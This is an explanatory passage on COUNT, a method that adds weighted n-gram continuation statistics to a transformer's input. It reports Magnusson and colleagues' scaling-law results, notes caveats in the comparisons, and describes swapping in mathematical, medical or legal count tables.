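A transformer already has a vector for each token it might predict, which it uses in its last step to score the candidates. COUNT takes the vectors of the eight most frequent continuations, multiplies each by its score and adds them up. It does this for up to six context lengths, averages the results and adds the average to the input. After "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern", for instance, the input would contain a strong hint of "Approach", which the network can use or ignore. If S is the score and B(w) is the vector for token w, the addition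 is

f = (1/6) · Σ over context lengths · Σ over the top 8 tokens w · S(w | context) · B(w)

The method adds no learned parameters, and its table, which takes up to 797 gigabytes, is stored in ordinary memory. Magnusson and colleagues trained networks of 60 million to 1 billion parameters with and without the method. Scaling laws fitted to the results suggest that a plain transformer would need 46 to 89% more computing power to reach the same loss as one using the method. To reach the same loss on answers to test questions, it would need 6 to 56% more.

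It is hard to tell from these results how the advantage changes with scale, because the four larger networks used the 797-gigabyte table and the three smaller ones used a 17-gigabyte table. All models of the same size also used the same learning rate, a practice that exaggerated the gains in Kocur's experiments.

The amount of text differs even more. The largest network trained on at most 51 billion tokens, while the counts came from over a hundred times as many. COUNT can therefore reduce estimation error as well, by supplying statistics from text that the network never trained on. This is useful when training takes a lot of compute and counting takes little, which was also Google's reason for counting trillions of tokens in 2007. A network trained on the whole corpus would probably gain less from COUNT, but nobody has yet published that test.

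Magnusson and colleagues also compared adding the counts at the input with the older approach of combining them with the network's predictions at the end. With the same counts, the input method did better than averaging or multiplying the probabilities. Including the counts at the output during training, as Li and colleagues had done, worked only as well as adding them after training. The input method probably does better because the network can learn when to rely on the counts, while a fixed mixture gives them the same weight whether or not the rest of the text supports the match.

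Because the table is separate from the network, its owner can also swap it without any training. Magnusson and colleagues took the finished 1-billion-parameter network and gave a quarter of the weight to counts from mathematical, medical or legal text. Loss on test questions fell in all three fields. Accuracy rose on average in mathematics and law, but the results in medicine were mixed.
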